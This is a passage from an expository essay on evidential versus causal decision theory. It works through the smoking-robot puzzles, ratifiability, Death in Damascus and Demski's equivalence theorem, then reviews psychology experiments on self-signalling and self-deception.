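If looking gave no evidence of the agent's type, x would be 0.5 and looking would be worth −46. Remaining ignorant is worth about −50, so the smoke-lover would pay to look.

A non-smoke-lover makes the same calculation with its own utilities:

V(look) = −102x − (1 − x) = −1 − 101x

With x at 0.5, looking is worth −51.5 to the agent, so it prefers not to know. It would refuse even if the information were free, because it fears that it would end up smoking. For the same reason, it wouldn't adopt a program that looks up its utilities.

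So only smoke-lovers want to look, which makes looking bad news. A smoke-lover is indifferent when 1 + 90x = 50, so x is about 0.54. Smoke-lovers therefore look only about 1.2 times as often as robots that look by accident. With 1,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1%, about 12 smoke-lovers and 10 non-smoke-lovers find out their type, and the other 1,978 robots do not. Making the information free would raise the ratio only to 1.25, the same as for robots that could adopt such a program.

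The same information would solve the problem if the robots couldn't avoid it. If a designer showed each robot's type to its epistemic module, receiving the information would not be evidence of the robot's type, and all the smoke-lovers would smoke except when exploring. But when an EDT robot has to decide whether to look, its decision is evidence of its type, just as smoking was.

CDT robots don't have this difficulty. In Treutlein's version, a CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of being a smoke-lover at 50% whether it looks or not. Smoking gains it 10 if it is one, and looking loses it 1 either way, so it expects 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 from looking, compared with 0 from abstaining without looking. It therefore looks, learns its type and smokes. In Demski's version, a CDT smoke-lover already smokes without looking, so it doesn't need to look. The option to look therefore fixes CDT's failure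 in the case Treutlein built against it, but EDT still fails in Demski's.

### When EDT avoids information

In their paper on EDT and the ostrich, Isaacs and Levinstein discuss two other cases in which EDT interferes with what an agent learns. In the first, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box before it chooses, unless it pays them $1. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. An agent that doesn't look will take only the closed box and probably find the million, so the EDT agent pays the $1 to avoid looking.

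Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this is EDT's worst failing, because the payment prevents a later choice that the agent already expects to regret. A smoke-loving robot, by contrast, refuses the information even though it would improve the robot's later choice by its present utilities. It refuses only because wanting the information is a bad sign.

Their second case, Torture, removes every later choice. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red, however the coin landed. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John sees a red light, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

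If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he might now be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged in the first. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his probability of torture falls. How far it falls depends on disputed questions about how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid these questions by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in an order set by a second coin. In this version, the probability of torture is about 87% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Under EDT, anyone who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay $1 for that difference, although paying has no effect on the coin.

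They compare this to a company that warns its customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. A customer who had paid the fee would find each warning less alarming, but would have just as many migraines. Under EDT, she has no reason to pay for future false warnings, since paying wouldn't change her expected number of migraines. But on receiving a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid in the past. In Torture, John's present choice is evidence of his past one, so under EDT he should pay now to get that good news.

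Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence can't help here. John's payment is evidence about the light because it shows what he does when he sees red, and no feeling or desire he notices beforehand could provide the same evidence. If they are right, the kind of self-knowledge Eells described would fix the smoking robots case but not EDT itself. It is less clear that more thorough self-knowledge would also fail. If John already knew for certain that he would pay, he would learn nothing about the other round by paying, and Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT's advice would plausibly change if the theory allowed only choices that still look best once the agent knows it has made them.

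## Should a choice survive the news that it was made?

Ratifiability is the requirement Isaacs and Levinstein mention, that a choice should still look best once the agent knows it has made it. Demski arrived at it in 2017 without at first recognizing it. Treutlein had just shown him that his gain rule failed, and Demski was looking for another way to use what an act reveals without treating the act as a cause of it.

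### Demski's second rule

An agent may choose act a only if, for every available act b,

E(U | a, do(a)) ≥ E(U | a, do(b))

The agent first updates its beliefs on the news that it has chosen act a. It then holds those beliefs fixed and evaluates every act by its effects. If a ranks best, the agent may choose it. Demski called this causal-evidential decision theory, since the update uses the choice as evidence, as EDT does, and the comparison counts only effects, as CDT does.

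The left-hand side is EDT's value for a. The principle behind this, which Sjölander states and statisticians call consistency, is that an intervention changes nothing if it sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway. The causal-evidential rule therefore differs from EDT only in how it evaluates the acts the agent did not choose. With two acts, the rule permits an act whenever its gain is not negative, whereas the earlier rule required the larger gain.

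Demski took the idea from correlated equilibrium, a concept in game theory. A traffic light is an everyday example. A driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red, so she wants to go, and a driver who sees red infers the opposite and wants to stop. Each driver learns from the signal both what to do and what the others see, and given that information nobody wants to disobey. In Demski's rule, the agent's own choice serves as the signal.

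Suppose the agent in Demski's version of the story is a smoke-lover, and let q be the probability it assigns to being one after learning what it chose. Smoking is then worth 10 − 100q and abstaining is worth −100q. Smoking is better by 10 for any q, so it is the only choice that survives the news. For a non-smoke-lover, only abstaining survives.

In Treutlein's version, smoking is worth 100q − 90 to a smoke-lover and abstaining is worth 0. Suppose that smoke-lovers usually smoke, so that 99% of smokers are smoke-lovers. Once a smoke-lover learns that it has chosen to smoke, q is 99% and it values smoking at 9, so smoking passes. If it learns instead that it has abstained, q is about 1% and it values smoking at −89, so abstaining also passes. The rule therefore allows either choice.

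The football fan has even more freedom, because all six of his options are equilibria. Once he has chosen any of the five mugs, he is 95% sure that it is the right one. Keeping to it is then worth 8.5, switching to another mug about −19.6, and buying nothing 0. If he chooses to buy nothing, he learns nothing about which mug is right, so each mug is worth −14, which is worse than 0. Demski therefore has to assume that the fan somehow chooses the right mug.

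### From Jeffrey to Joyce

Demski soon realized that his rule was the ratifiability condition from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the book that set out EDT. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes Jeffrey's advice to choose what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Jeffrey gave no formal definition. Halpern uses William Harper's, which matches Demski's inequality when the acts do not influence the states of the world.

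Jeffrey wanted to bring EDT closer to CDT in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a further $1,000 in an open one. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the closed box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

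V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

Standard EDT therefore takes one box ("one-boxes"). CDT takes both ("two-boxes") because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. One-boxing is not ratifiable, since an agent that has chosen it values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000. Two-boxing is ratifiable, since an agent that has chosen it values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000.

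Brian Skyrms later showed that, on a reasonable interpretation, perhaps the only one, the condition makes Jeffrey's theory, EDT, select the acts that CDT would select if it started from beliefs already updated on which act the agent will choose. Causal theorists then used the condition to reply to examples like Egan's. Joyce distinguishes what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do, and Demski reads him as holding that CDT was always meant to reach equilibria of this kind.

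Philosophers disagree about whether a choice must always meet the condition. According to Halpern, Skyrms thinks the condition is appropriate only in some situations, while Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, seems to think it is always appropriate. Halpern would follow CDT and accept some regret afterwards.

### When several choices pass

If more than one choice is ratifiable, the obvious way to select among them is to take the one with the highest expected utility. In Treutlein's version, the agent would then smoke, which is worth 9 after the news, rather than abstain, which is worth 0.

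In Demski's counterexample, smoke-lovers assign an extra −1,000 to being smoke-lovers. This lowers the value of both acts equally once the agent has updated, so the same choices are ratifiable as before. But if smoke-lovers smoke, one that smokes expects 9 − 990 = −981, and if they all abstain, one that abstains expects 0 − 500 = −500. Selecting by expected utility now favours abstaining, which repeats EDT's original mistake at the stage of choosing an equilibrium. The agent is a smoke-lover whatever it does, so abstaining only loses it the 10 units that smoking would have brought.

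Selecting by gain does no better, because it favours abstaining in Treutlein's version. Demski then considered using CDT to choose among the equilibria. A smoke-lover that uses its initial 50% belief will then abstain, as it did under ordinary CDT. If it instead updates on which equilibrium it has selected, CDT favours whichever equilibrium that is, so the choice remains unsettled. Demski concluded that the selection problem apparently has no good answer, beyond saying that it is the original problem of choosing an act.

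### When no choice passes

Paul's decision about the psychopath button has no ratifiable answer, since he would want to reverse either choice.

Matching pennies is a simpler case. Two players each show heads or tails. Suppose you win 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and your opponent predicts your choice correctly 80% of the time. If you learn that you have chosen heads, heads is worth 0.2 to you and tails 0.8, and if you learn that you have chosen tails, the values are reversed.

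The usual remedy is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act. If you toss a fair coin that your opponent can't predict, both acts are worth 0.5 and you have no reason to change your strategy. Halpern proves that a ratifiable choice exists whenever two conditions hold. First, randomizing must not affect the outcomes itself, so a mixture of acts produces the corresponding mixture of outcomes. Second, randomizing must not itself be evidence, so what the agent learns from choosing a mixture is the corresponding average of what it would learn from choosing each act. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, to show that at least one mixture still looks best to an agent that has chosen it.

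In Halpern's example of a failure, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it thinks the agent will not choose. If the agent has a fair randomizing device, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable. But suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomize. Then an agent that has decided to randomize wants the red box, one that has decided on red wants blue, and one that has decided on blue wants red.

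Harper was willing to call cases without a ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and accept that CDT gives no recommendation in them. Halpern answers that randomizing takes mental effort, and that including that effort as a disadvantage is not pathological. If randomizing reduces players' payoffs in rock-paper-scissors even slightly, the game has no equilibrium.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows that, even if we drop ratifiability, CDT can fail to recommend the right act to an agent that can't randomize, whatever the agent initially believes it will do. In the paper's example, an agent may be either the real chooser or a simulation. The best policy to adopt in advance is to take no box, but as long as the agent gives some probability to being the real chooser, CDT recommends taking a box whatever the agent expects itself to do.

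Demski thinks an agent can have a mixed strategy without a coin or other randomizing device. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and are fairly good at predicting each other. If Alice expects to play rock, she worries that Bob foresees this and will play paper, so she leans towards scissors, but then she has the same worry about scissors. She becomes less certain of her own move until no option looks better than another. She will still play one definite move. On this view, a mixed strategy is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to take each act, and deciding means arriving at that estimate.

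### When CDT and EDT must agree

Later, Demski used this kind of self-knowledge to prove that CDT and EDT allow exactly the same strategies under four assumptions. He represents a decision problem as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node, D, is the agent's mixed strategy, and another, A, is the act it takes. The assumptions are:

1. Both theories use the same graph. CDT reads its arrows as causal, and EDT uses only its probabilities.
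2. The agent explores, so every act has at least a small probability ε.
3. The agent knows its strategy when it evaluates its acts, and the strategy gives more than the minimum probability only to acts that then look best.
4. Nothing influences the act directly except the strategy.

To prove the result, let d be the strategy, a any act, and x the state of everything that the act does not affect, including the agent's type. Because only the strategy influences the act, an agent that knows its strategy learns nothing about x from the act. An intervention on the act tells it nothing about x either. So

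P(x | d, a) = P(x | d) = P(x | d, do(a))

The effects of the act, given x and d, are the same whether the agent takes it in the ordinary way or an intervention sets it. Averaging over x gives

E(U | d, a) = Σₓ P(x | d) · E(U | x, d, a) = E(U | d, do(a))

EDT and CDT therefore assign every act the same value, and a strategy that satisfies the third assumption under one theory satisfies it under the other.

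The theorem establishes that the two theories allow the same strategies. It does not establish that there is only one such strategy, that the agent will do well, or that the theories would break ties in the same way. Demski addresses tie-breaking with a second version, in which each theory turns beliefs into a strategy by some fixed and continuous rule. The agent then needs only approximate self-knowledge, enough to exclude strategies whose probabilities differ from its own by more than a small proportion. As that proportion shrinks, so does the greatest possible difference between the EDT and CDT values.

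Using a single graph ensures that the two theories are applied to the same problem. Exploration keeps the conditional probabilities defined. If the agent lacked self-knowledge, its act would be evidence of its strategy, and therefore of whatever shaped that strategy.

The fourth assumption, which Demski calls implementability, excludes influences that bypass the decision. Suppose robots of both types choose to abstain, but smoke-lovers slip and smoke 2% of the time and the others 1%. A robot learns nothing about its type from knowing that it has chosen to abstain, but smoking would still raise its probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 67%. With Demski's original payoffs, EDT then permits smoke-lovers to abstain and CDT does not. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point about two prisoners who may slip when carrying out their choices. If the slips are correlated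 and do not come from the prisoners' beliefs, desires and deliberation alone, knowing those attitudes cannot remove the correlation. The paper adds that rational people should expect to slip sometimes.

### Predictors who foresee the coin

A perfect predictor also violates implementability, because it foresees the act itself, including the result of any randomizing. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that knows its strategy would still learn from its act what is in the closed box, so it one-boxes, while a CDT agent two-boxes.

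The Death in Damascus story shows the disagreement more clearly. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) discusses a version in which Death tells Tereza that he will come for her tomorrow. He reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing lowers it by 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
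| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is always right, EDT assigns 0 to staying and −1 to fleeing, so Tereza stays. Neither act is ratifiable, since whichever city she chooses, she would rather be in the other. In the ratifiable mixture, she flees slightly less than half the time. (With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, these payoffs imply about 45%, though Khan gives 47.4%.) Demski compares this to frantic randomizing in the hope that Death will make a mistake. Since a perfect Death makes no mistakes, the mixture never saves Tereza, and she gets −1 instead of 0 whenever she flees to Aleppo.

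Demski responded by changing the causal graph. He proposed the Law of Logical Causality, under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if conditioning on the event changes the probability it assigns to that act. Tereza would have to treat Death's appointment as an effect of where she goes, and under CDT she should then stay. The hunter's list remains a cause, because a robot that knew its own decision would learn nothing more about its act from the list.

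Demski admitted that the proposal was far from watertight. A commenter raised the case of an agent whose actions correlate with whether the mathematics it reasons with is consistent. Under the law, the agent would treat that consistency as something it controls, and Demski agreed that this seems to get the agent into trouble.

### What the theorem requires of the robots

In the EDT equilibrium of Demski's original story, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time and non-smoke-lovers 1% of the time. A robot that knew these frequencies and its own would know its type. If it learned it was a smoke-lover, it would smoke whenever it was not exploring, so the equilibrium could not last.

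It also wouldn't be stable for both types to smoke equally often. A robot could then learn nothing from its own smoking rate, so smoking would be no evidence of danger, and smoke-lovers would prefer to smoke. If robots know how often they themselves smoke, the only stable pattern under EDT is the CDT one, in which smoke-lovers smoke and the others abstain. EDT makes its mistake only if robots know how often each type smokes but not their own rate.

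The self-knowledge must also be fairly precise. The two rates differ by a factor of just 1.5, so a robot that knew only that its rate was between 1% and 1.5% would learn nothing about its type.

Knowing one's strategy is different from knowing that one is not exploring, which made EDT smoke-lovers even less willing to smoke. A robot that knows only that it is not exploring still treats its choice as open and considers what smoking would reveal about its type, whereas a robot that knows its strategy has already taken that information into account.

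In Treutlein's version, self-knowledge makes EDT and CDT agree but doesn't settle what to do. If smoke-lovers smoke, each can infer from its strategy that it is a smoke-lover, and it values smoking at 10. If both types abstain except when exploring, a robot can't infer its type from its strategy, and a smoke-lover values smoking at −40. When the types are equally common, EDT and CDT permit both patterns. In the second, every smoke-lover forgoes 10 units that it would have gained by following self-confident decision theory.

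### Objections to the theorem

The theorem assumes the kind of self-knowledge that Demski's robots lack. It explains why they go wrong under EDT, but it doesn't show that EDT is a good guide for them. A commenter made the related complaint that if an introspective EDT agent imagines taking a different act, that act would ordinarily be excellent evidence that it had decided differently, and so that its decision had different causes. Demski's agent holds its decision fixed while it imagines the act, which the commenter found unusual.

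Demski answers that the assumption is weaker than it looks, because an agent needs to know only its probabilities of acting in its present situation. It might learn these from its source code, from experience, or from a decision rule that searches for a strategy the agent would still choose if it knew that strategy was its own. Such a search could work even for the robots. A smoke-lover's decision module could suppose that it smokes at the smoke-lovers' rate, find that smoking then looks best, and adopt that strategy, while its epistemic module stayed ignorant. But a designer who added this search would be replacing ordinary EDT rather than just giving it more information. Demski also argues that defenders of CDT cannot easily reject ratifiability, since they rely on it to answer other counterexamples. This is a good objection to Joyce, but a weaker one to someone who, like Halpern, accepts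 regret.

Evidentialists have a different complaint. Many people favour EDT because it gets the million in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, but an EDT agent that knows its own strategy can fail to do either. A realistic predictor in Newcomb's problem might foresee an agent's strategy but not its random choices. Once the agent knows its strategy, its act gives it no further evidence about the closed box, so it takes both boxes. With Huttegger's probabilities, and leaving exploration aside, it can expect $101,000, whereas an EDT agent without this self-knowledge would one-box and expect $900,000. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows its strategy defects against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers. Demski accepts these results and thinks such problems call for choosing policies in advance, bargaining and similar methods rather than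 a better way of evaluating single acts.

### Weakening the assumptions

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (2018), Demski tried to do without exploration by using Jessica Taylor's version of EDT. In this version, if an agent never takes an act, the probabilities conditional on that act are defined as the limit of a sequence in which the agent takes it more and more rarely. Suppose that an agent can pick up either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its beliefs about taking the $10 are unconstrained, and it will keep taking the $5 if it believes that taking the $10 would turn out badly enough. If it had any positive probability of taking the $10, it would see that $10 is better. Taylor's agent therefore takes the $10 without exploring. Her results also show that the required self-knowledge is possible, so some strategy can meet the theorem's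 conditions.

The limits do not replace exploration as a way of learning. Demski imagines doors that may hide monsters able to destroy the universe, where the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores will eventually open such a door, but without exploring it may never learn that the doors are safe.

Demski calls implementability the shakiest of his assumptions. His main defence is that an agent that experiments repeatedly will find that other apparent causes of its act behave like effects, and should treat them as effects. A commenter objected that two distant copies of a deterministic agent with the same information will always act alike, but their acts can't be effects of each other. Demski replied that he had in mind a form of CDT with logical causes as well as physical ones, in which an agent controls what its exact copy does. This form of CDT is quite close to functional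 decision theory, and a defender of ordinary CDT need not accept it.

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, argues from learning instead. An agent's predictions about what its acts would bring about should not contain errors that experience could systematically correct. In an unfair game of matching pennies, the opponent sees your move before playing, so you always get 0, although the other move would have given you 1 if the opponent's play had stayed the same. A CDT agent learns to expect 1/2 from either move and keeps getting 0. If it could decline to play and receive 1/4, it would still play. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing and would take the 1/4. (Demski's text has the EDT agent pursuing the illusory 1/2, evidently by a slip.)

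His later post *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that one can exploit CDT with a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. It concedes that both theories make agents act inconsistently over time, but holds that only CDT can be exploited this way. It leaves open how much weight such arguments deserve.

As Demski himself points out, the argument from learning covers only acts that an agent keeps taking. An agent can hold mistaken beliefs about an act it never takes, and neither experience nor bets will expose them. In XOR blackmail, a CDT agent that receives the demand refuses to pay and can correctly expect a scandal, while an EDT agent pays and correctly expects none. Their forecasts for the acts they take are equally accurate, yet they act differently.

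### How an agent might come to know its choice

Philosophers have tried to explain how deliberation could produce the self-knowledge that ratifiability presupposes. Skyrms modelled an agent in Newcomb's problem whose probability of two-boxing rises while two-boxing has the higher expected utility and falls while one-boxing does. As the agent becomes certain of either choice, its act provides less evidence about what is in the closed box.

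The two choices have equal expected utility when the million is 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in the open box. An agent that begins undecided moves towards one-boxing until the gap shrinks to this size, then stops, nearly certain that it will take one box. An agent that begins nearly certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing. Deliberation therefore doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT. The stopping point resembles the equilibrium among the EDT robots, where smoke-lovers are indifferent at a gap of 10 percentage points, except that here the adjustment happens within one agent's deliberation.

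Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon, because two acts can have the same expected utility while the agent still has something to learn about its own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, deliberation continues to reduce the information the act carries until there is none left, however certain or torn the agent is. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it ends up two-boxing.

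Khan shows that this does not extend to Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, once the act carries no information, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the agent thinks is in the closed box, so the route its deliberation took doesn't matter. In Death in Damascus, the better act depends on which probability Tereza's deliberation happened to reach. Once her act no longer tells her where Death will be, staying is better if she puts the probability that he is in Aleppo above 45%, and fleeing is better if she puts it below. Khan concludes that making EDT agree with Joyce's version of CDT here would take further, questionable assumptions.

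Huttegger accepts that his reconciliation of EDT and CDT has limits. He says an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule it endorses. The two theories may still conflict for an agent that suspects hidden influences on its choices, and he regards such an agent as less than fully effective.

Demski's robots meet the first part of this description because, apart from exploration and small errors, their probabilities, utilities and decision rule determine what they do. But Huttegger's model does not help them, because it also assumes that an agent has introspective access to its attitudes. He defends this assumption by citing the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without such access. At least for utilities, a robot can act without it, because its decision module can multiply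 by numbers about which its epistemic module has no information. Such a robot has no evidence from which to learn what it wants, however long it deliberates.

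## Do people choose acts for what the acts say about their preferences?

People have better access to their desires than Demski's robots do, but they may still be unsure how generous, brave or self-controlled they are. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes and preferences by observing what they do, much as they would work out somebody else's. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review the economic research that builds on this idea in *Identity as Self-Image*. If people learn about themselves from their acts and care about what they learn, they have a reason to choose acts that will be good news about themselves. Economists call choosing acts for this reason self-signalling.

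### A utility function that includes good news

Bodner and Prelec introduced a formal model of self-signalling in 1995. It concerns a trait that matters to a person, that she can't observe by introspection, and that her acts may reveal. Her type, t, is the version of the trait she actually has. The total utility of an act x is

V(x, t) = u(x, t) + λ · Σₛ v(s) · P(s | x)

The first term is the outcome utility, which is what the act is worth to her apart from what it reveals about her type. The sum runs over every type s she might be, where v(s) is how pleased she would be to discover that she is of type s, and P(s | x) is the probability she gives to being of type s after seeing herself do x. The change an act makes to this sum is its diagnostic utility, and λ is the weight she gives it.

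Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe a mind in which one part chooses acts and another interprets them without access to the first part's motives, much like the robots' decision and epistemic modules. Demski called his robots a bad design, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that this kind of ignorance could be useful. One good day's work on a dissertation hardly changes a student's chance of finishing it, so she needs some way to reward herself for persisting. The part that hands out the reward needs to judge by what she does, because she could earn it too easily if it relied on her feelings and intentions.

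### Taking one's acts at face value

What an act reveals depends on whether the person allows for her own wish for good news. Suppose that half of all people are generous and half are selfish, and nobody knows which she is. Each can give some money to charity or keep it. Keeping it has an outcome utility of 0 for everyone, while giving is worth 1 to a generous person and −3 to a selfish one. Being sure that she is generous is worth 10 to either type, and being sure that she is selfish is worth 0. For a selfish person,

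V(give) = −3 + 10λ · P(generous | give)

V(keep) = 10λ · P(generous | keep)

Someone who takes her acts at face value assumes she chose them for their outcomes alone. Only generous people would give for that reason, so she treats giving as proof she is generous and keeping as proof she is selfish. If λ is 0.5, a selfish person values giving at −3 + 5 = 2 and keeping at 0. Everyone therefore gives and concludes they are generous, although half of them are selfish.

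Someone who knows about the motive discounts her good behaviour. Her beliefs must match how often each type gives. If every selfish person gave, only half of the givers would be generous, and giving would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 to a selfish person, who would rather keep the money. If no selfish person gave, giving would be worth 2, so selfish people would start giving. In equilibrium, two-thirds of selfish people give, 60% of givers are generous, and giving and keeping the money are both worth 0 to a selfish person.

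| Weight of the news (λ) | Selfish people who give, at face value | Selfish people who give, if they discount | Probability of being generous for a giver who discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | none | 100% |
| 0.5 | all | two-thirds | 60% |
| 0.8 | all | all | 50% |

In the last row, giving doesn't improve anyone's opinion of herself, since it leaves her estimated chance of being generous at 50%, where it started. Selfish people still give because keeping the money would mark them as selfish. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with a doctoral student who has little to show for six years' work. Saying that she will finish on schedule may not reassure her much, but saying that she won't would be clear evidence that she won't. So she keeps saying that she will, whether or not she believes it.

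### How this differs from the robots' problem

When everybody gives, P(generous | keep) is undefined, just as P(smoke-lover | smoke) was when no robot smoked. Exploration again makes it defined. Suppose that people of both types occasionally keep the money by accident, at the same low rate. With λ at 0.8, selfish people then keep it seven times as often as generous people, so a person who keeps it has a one in eight chance of being generous. This makes giving and keeping both worth 1 to a selfish person.

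An EDT smoke-lover in Demski's version makes the same kind of calculation. It values smoking at 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke), which is Bodner and Prelec's formula with λ equal to 1 and a value of −100 for being a smoke-lover. In both cases, how strongly an act indicates a type depends on how often each type performs it, and equilibrium occurs when the disutility of the bad news cancels the gain in outcome utility.

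But the robot's −100 represents its destruction, which will happen whatever the robot believes. The donor's 10 represents a feeling that comes from her belief about herself, and giving causes that belief. A CDT agent with her preferences would therefore also give, whereas a CDT smoke-lover smokes. The donor's interest in good news is part of her utility function, while the robot's comes from its decision rule.

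Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also warn against confusing their model with EDT, but for a different reason. The person's actual hidden type appears in their formula but not in EDT's. This difference doesn't distinguish their model from Demski's robots, whose decision modules also use the utilities of their actual type.

### An arm in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) reported the best-known experiment on this subject in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, the subjects kept it there until they could no longer bear the pain. Quattrone and Tversky then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life, and said that the effect of exercise on a person's tolerance for cold would show whether she had it. They told some subjects that a bad heart increases tolerance,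 and others that it reduces it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the subjects put their arms back in the water.

Most subjects' tolerance for cold water changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although enduring cold water can't cure an inborn condition. Exercise or practice can't explain this, because either would have affected both groups the same way. Suggestion might explain part of it. A subject who assumed she was healthy would have expected the healthy pattern, and that expectation could have changed how much the water hurt.

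Afterwards, a significant minority admitted that they had tried to influence the result, and these subjects were pessimistic about their hearts. Like the donor who discounts, they knew why they had acted, so they took little comfort from their performance. The others seem to have accepted their performance as evidence about their hearts.

The philosopher Alfred Mele doubts that the subjects who denied trying had set out to deceive themselves. He thinks their wish to be healthy made them change how long they held out, and also made them believe they weren't doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that they doubt a wish alone could do this, because something in a subject must have registered her natural level of tolerance to shift her away from it.

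Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe such behaviour in causal terms. A subject who deliberately holds out longer is intervening on her own endurance, so her endurance is no longer a sign of her health, but she chooses to see it as something she has only observed. They argue that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view, and they tested this in four dot-tracking experiments. It is much easier to be vague about when cold becomes unbearable than about whether one has smoked a cigarette.

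### Confirming a blind guess

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would deceive themselves repeatedly, and at a cost. They showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students, none of whom was familiar with the script, and asked whether each character looked more "male" or "female". Students earned 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group.

The students then saw the same characters again in a new order. This time they had to guess whether the next character would be male or female before it appeared, and then classify it. The guess and the classification could each earn 2 cents, but the students got no feedback until the end. The three best performers would also get a $40 bonus. One group competed for it on the accuracy of their classifications, and the other on the accuracy of their guesses.

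A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character she had earlier called female could stay with her earlier view or change it to fit the guess. Changing it would not make the guess any more accurate, but it would let her feel that she had guessed well. Since people also change their minds for no particular reason, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compared these changes with changes that went against the guess:

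| Bonus for | Changes that confirmed the guess | Changes that contradicted it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The bias was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on the guesses, as the model predicts. By a separate statistical test, 73% of the students in that group were biased, compared with 53% in the other. A bonus for guessing may also have made students keep their guesses more firmly in mind, which could have influenced what they saw even without a wish for good news.

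The bias also cost little. Among the 30 most biased students, accuracy fell from 66.2% in the first round to 62.8% in the second, a drop worth about 7 cents in payments for correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that people will give up a little accuracy for good news, but it doesn't show that they would give up much.

The students' confidence fits the distinction between the two ways of interpreting an act. Those with a moderate bias confirmed 63% of their guesses and became more confident after doing so. The most biased confirmed 76%. They did not become more confident when they confirmed a guess, but lost some confidence when they contradicted one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that the most biased students were aware of what they were doing, since nobody can expect three out of four blind guesses to be right. This is an interpretation, because the study didn't measure awareness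 directly.

Other experiments examine how long people keep believing a flattering result. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), some participants had an answer key for the first of four general knowledge tests. They used it, then predicted overly high scores for later tests that came without a key. *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025) repeated the design with different kinds of feedback. Participants who had used the answers were still overconfident on the fourth test if they received no feedback or ambiguous feedback, but accurate negative feedback removed the overconfidence by the third. A person whose only evidence about herself was her own acts would not have such feedback to correct her.

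### Choosing not to know whom one harms

Choices about charity and fairness are a more natural test, because most people would like to think of themselves as kind. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007. Participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they know that taking $6 will leave another participant with $1 instead of $5, 74% take the $5.

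In the main version, she doesn't know how her choice will affect the other person. The $6 option is equally likely to be worse or better for that person, and she can click a button to find out which. Only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't took the $6. Somebody willing to give up $1 so that another person gains $4 should always click, because the information is free. But somebody who expects to be selfish can take the $6 without learning whether it harms anyone, and still think of herself as fair.

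Not wanting to know is bad news here, since most people who don't look go on to choose selfishly, whereas in the robots' case it was bad news to want to know one's type. Not looking works only if a person finds her ignorance easier to excuse or forget than an openly selfish choice.

Only 32 people in the original experiment decided whether to click, but the result has been replicated. Bénabou and Henkel cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 22 studies and 6,531 participants, in which 40% avoided the information. In one replication, the experimenters could not link choices to individuals, and 53% still avoided the information, so a wish to impress the experimenter is not the main explanation.

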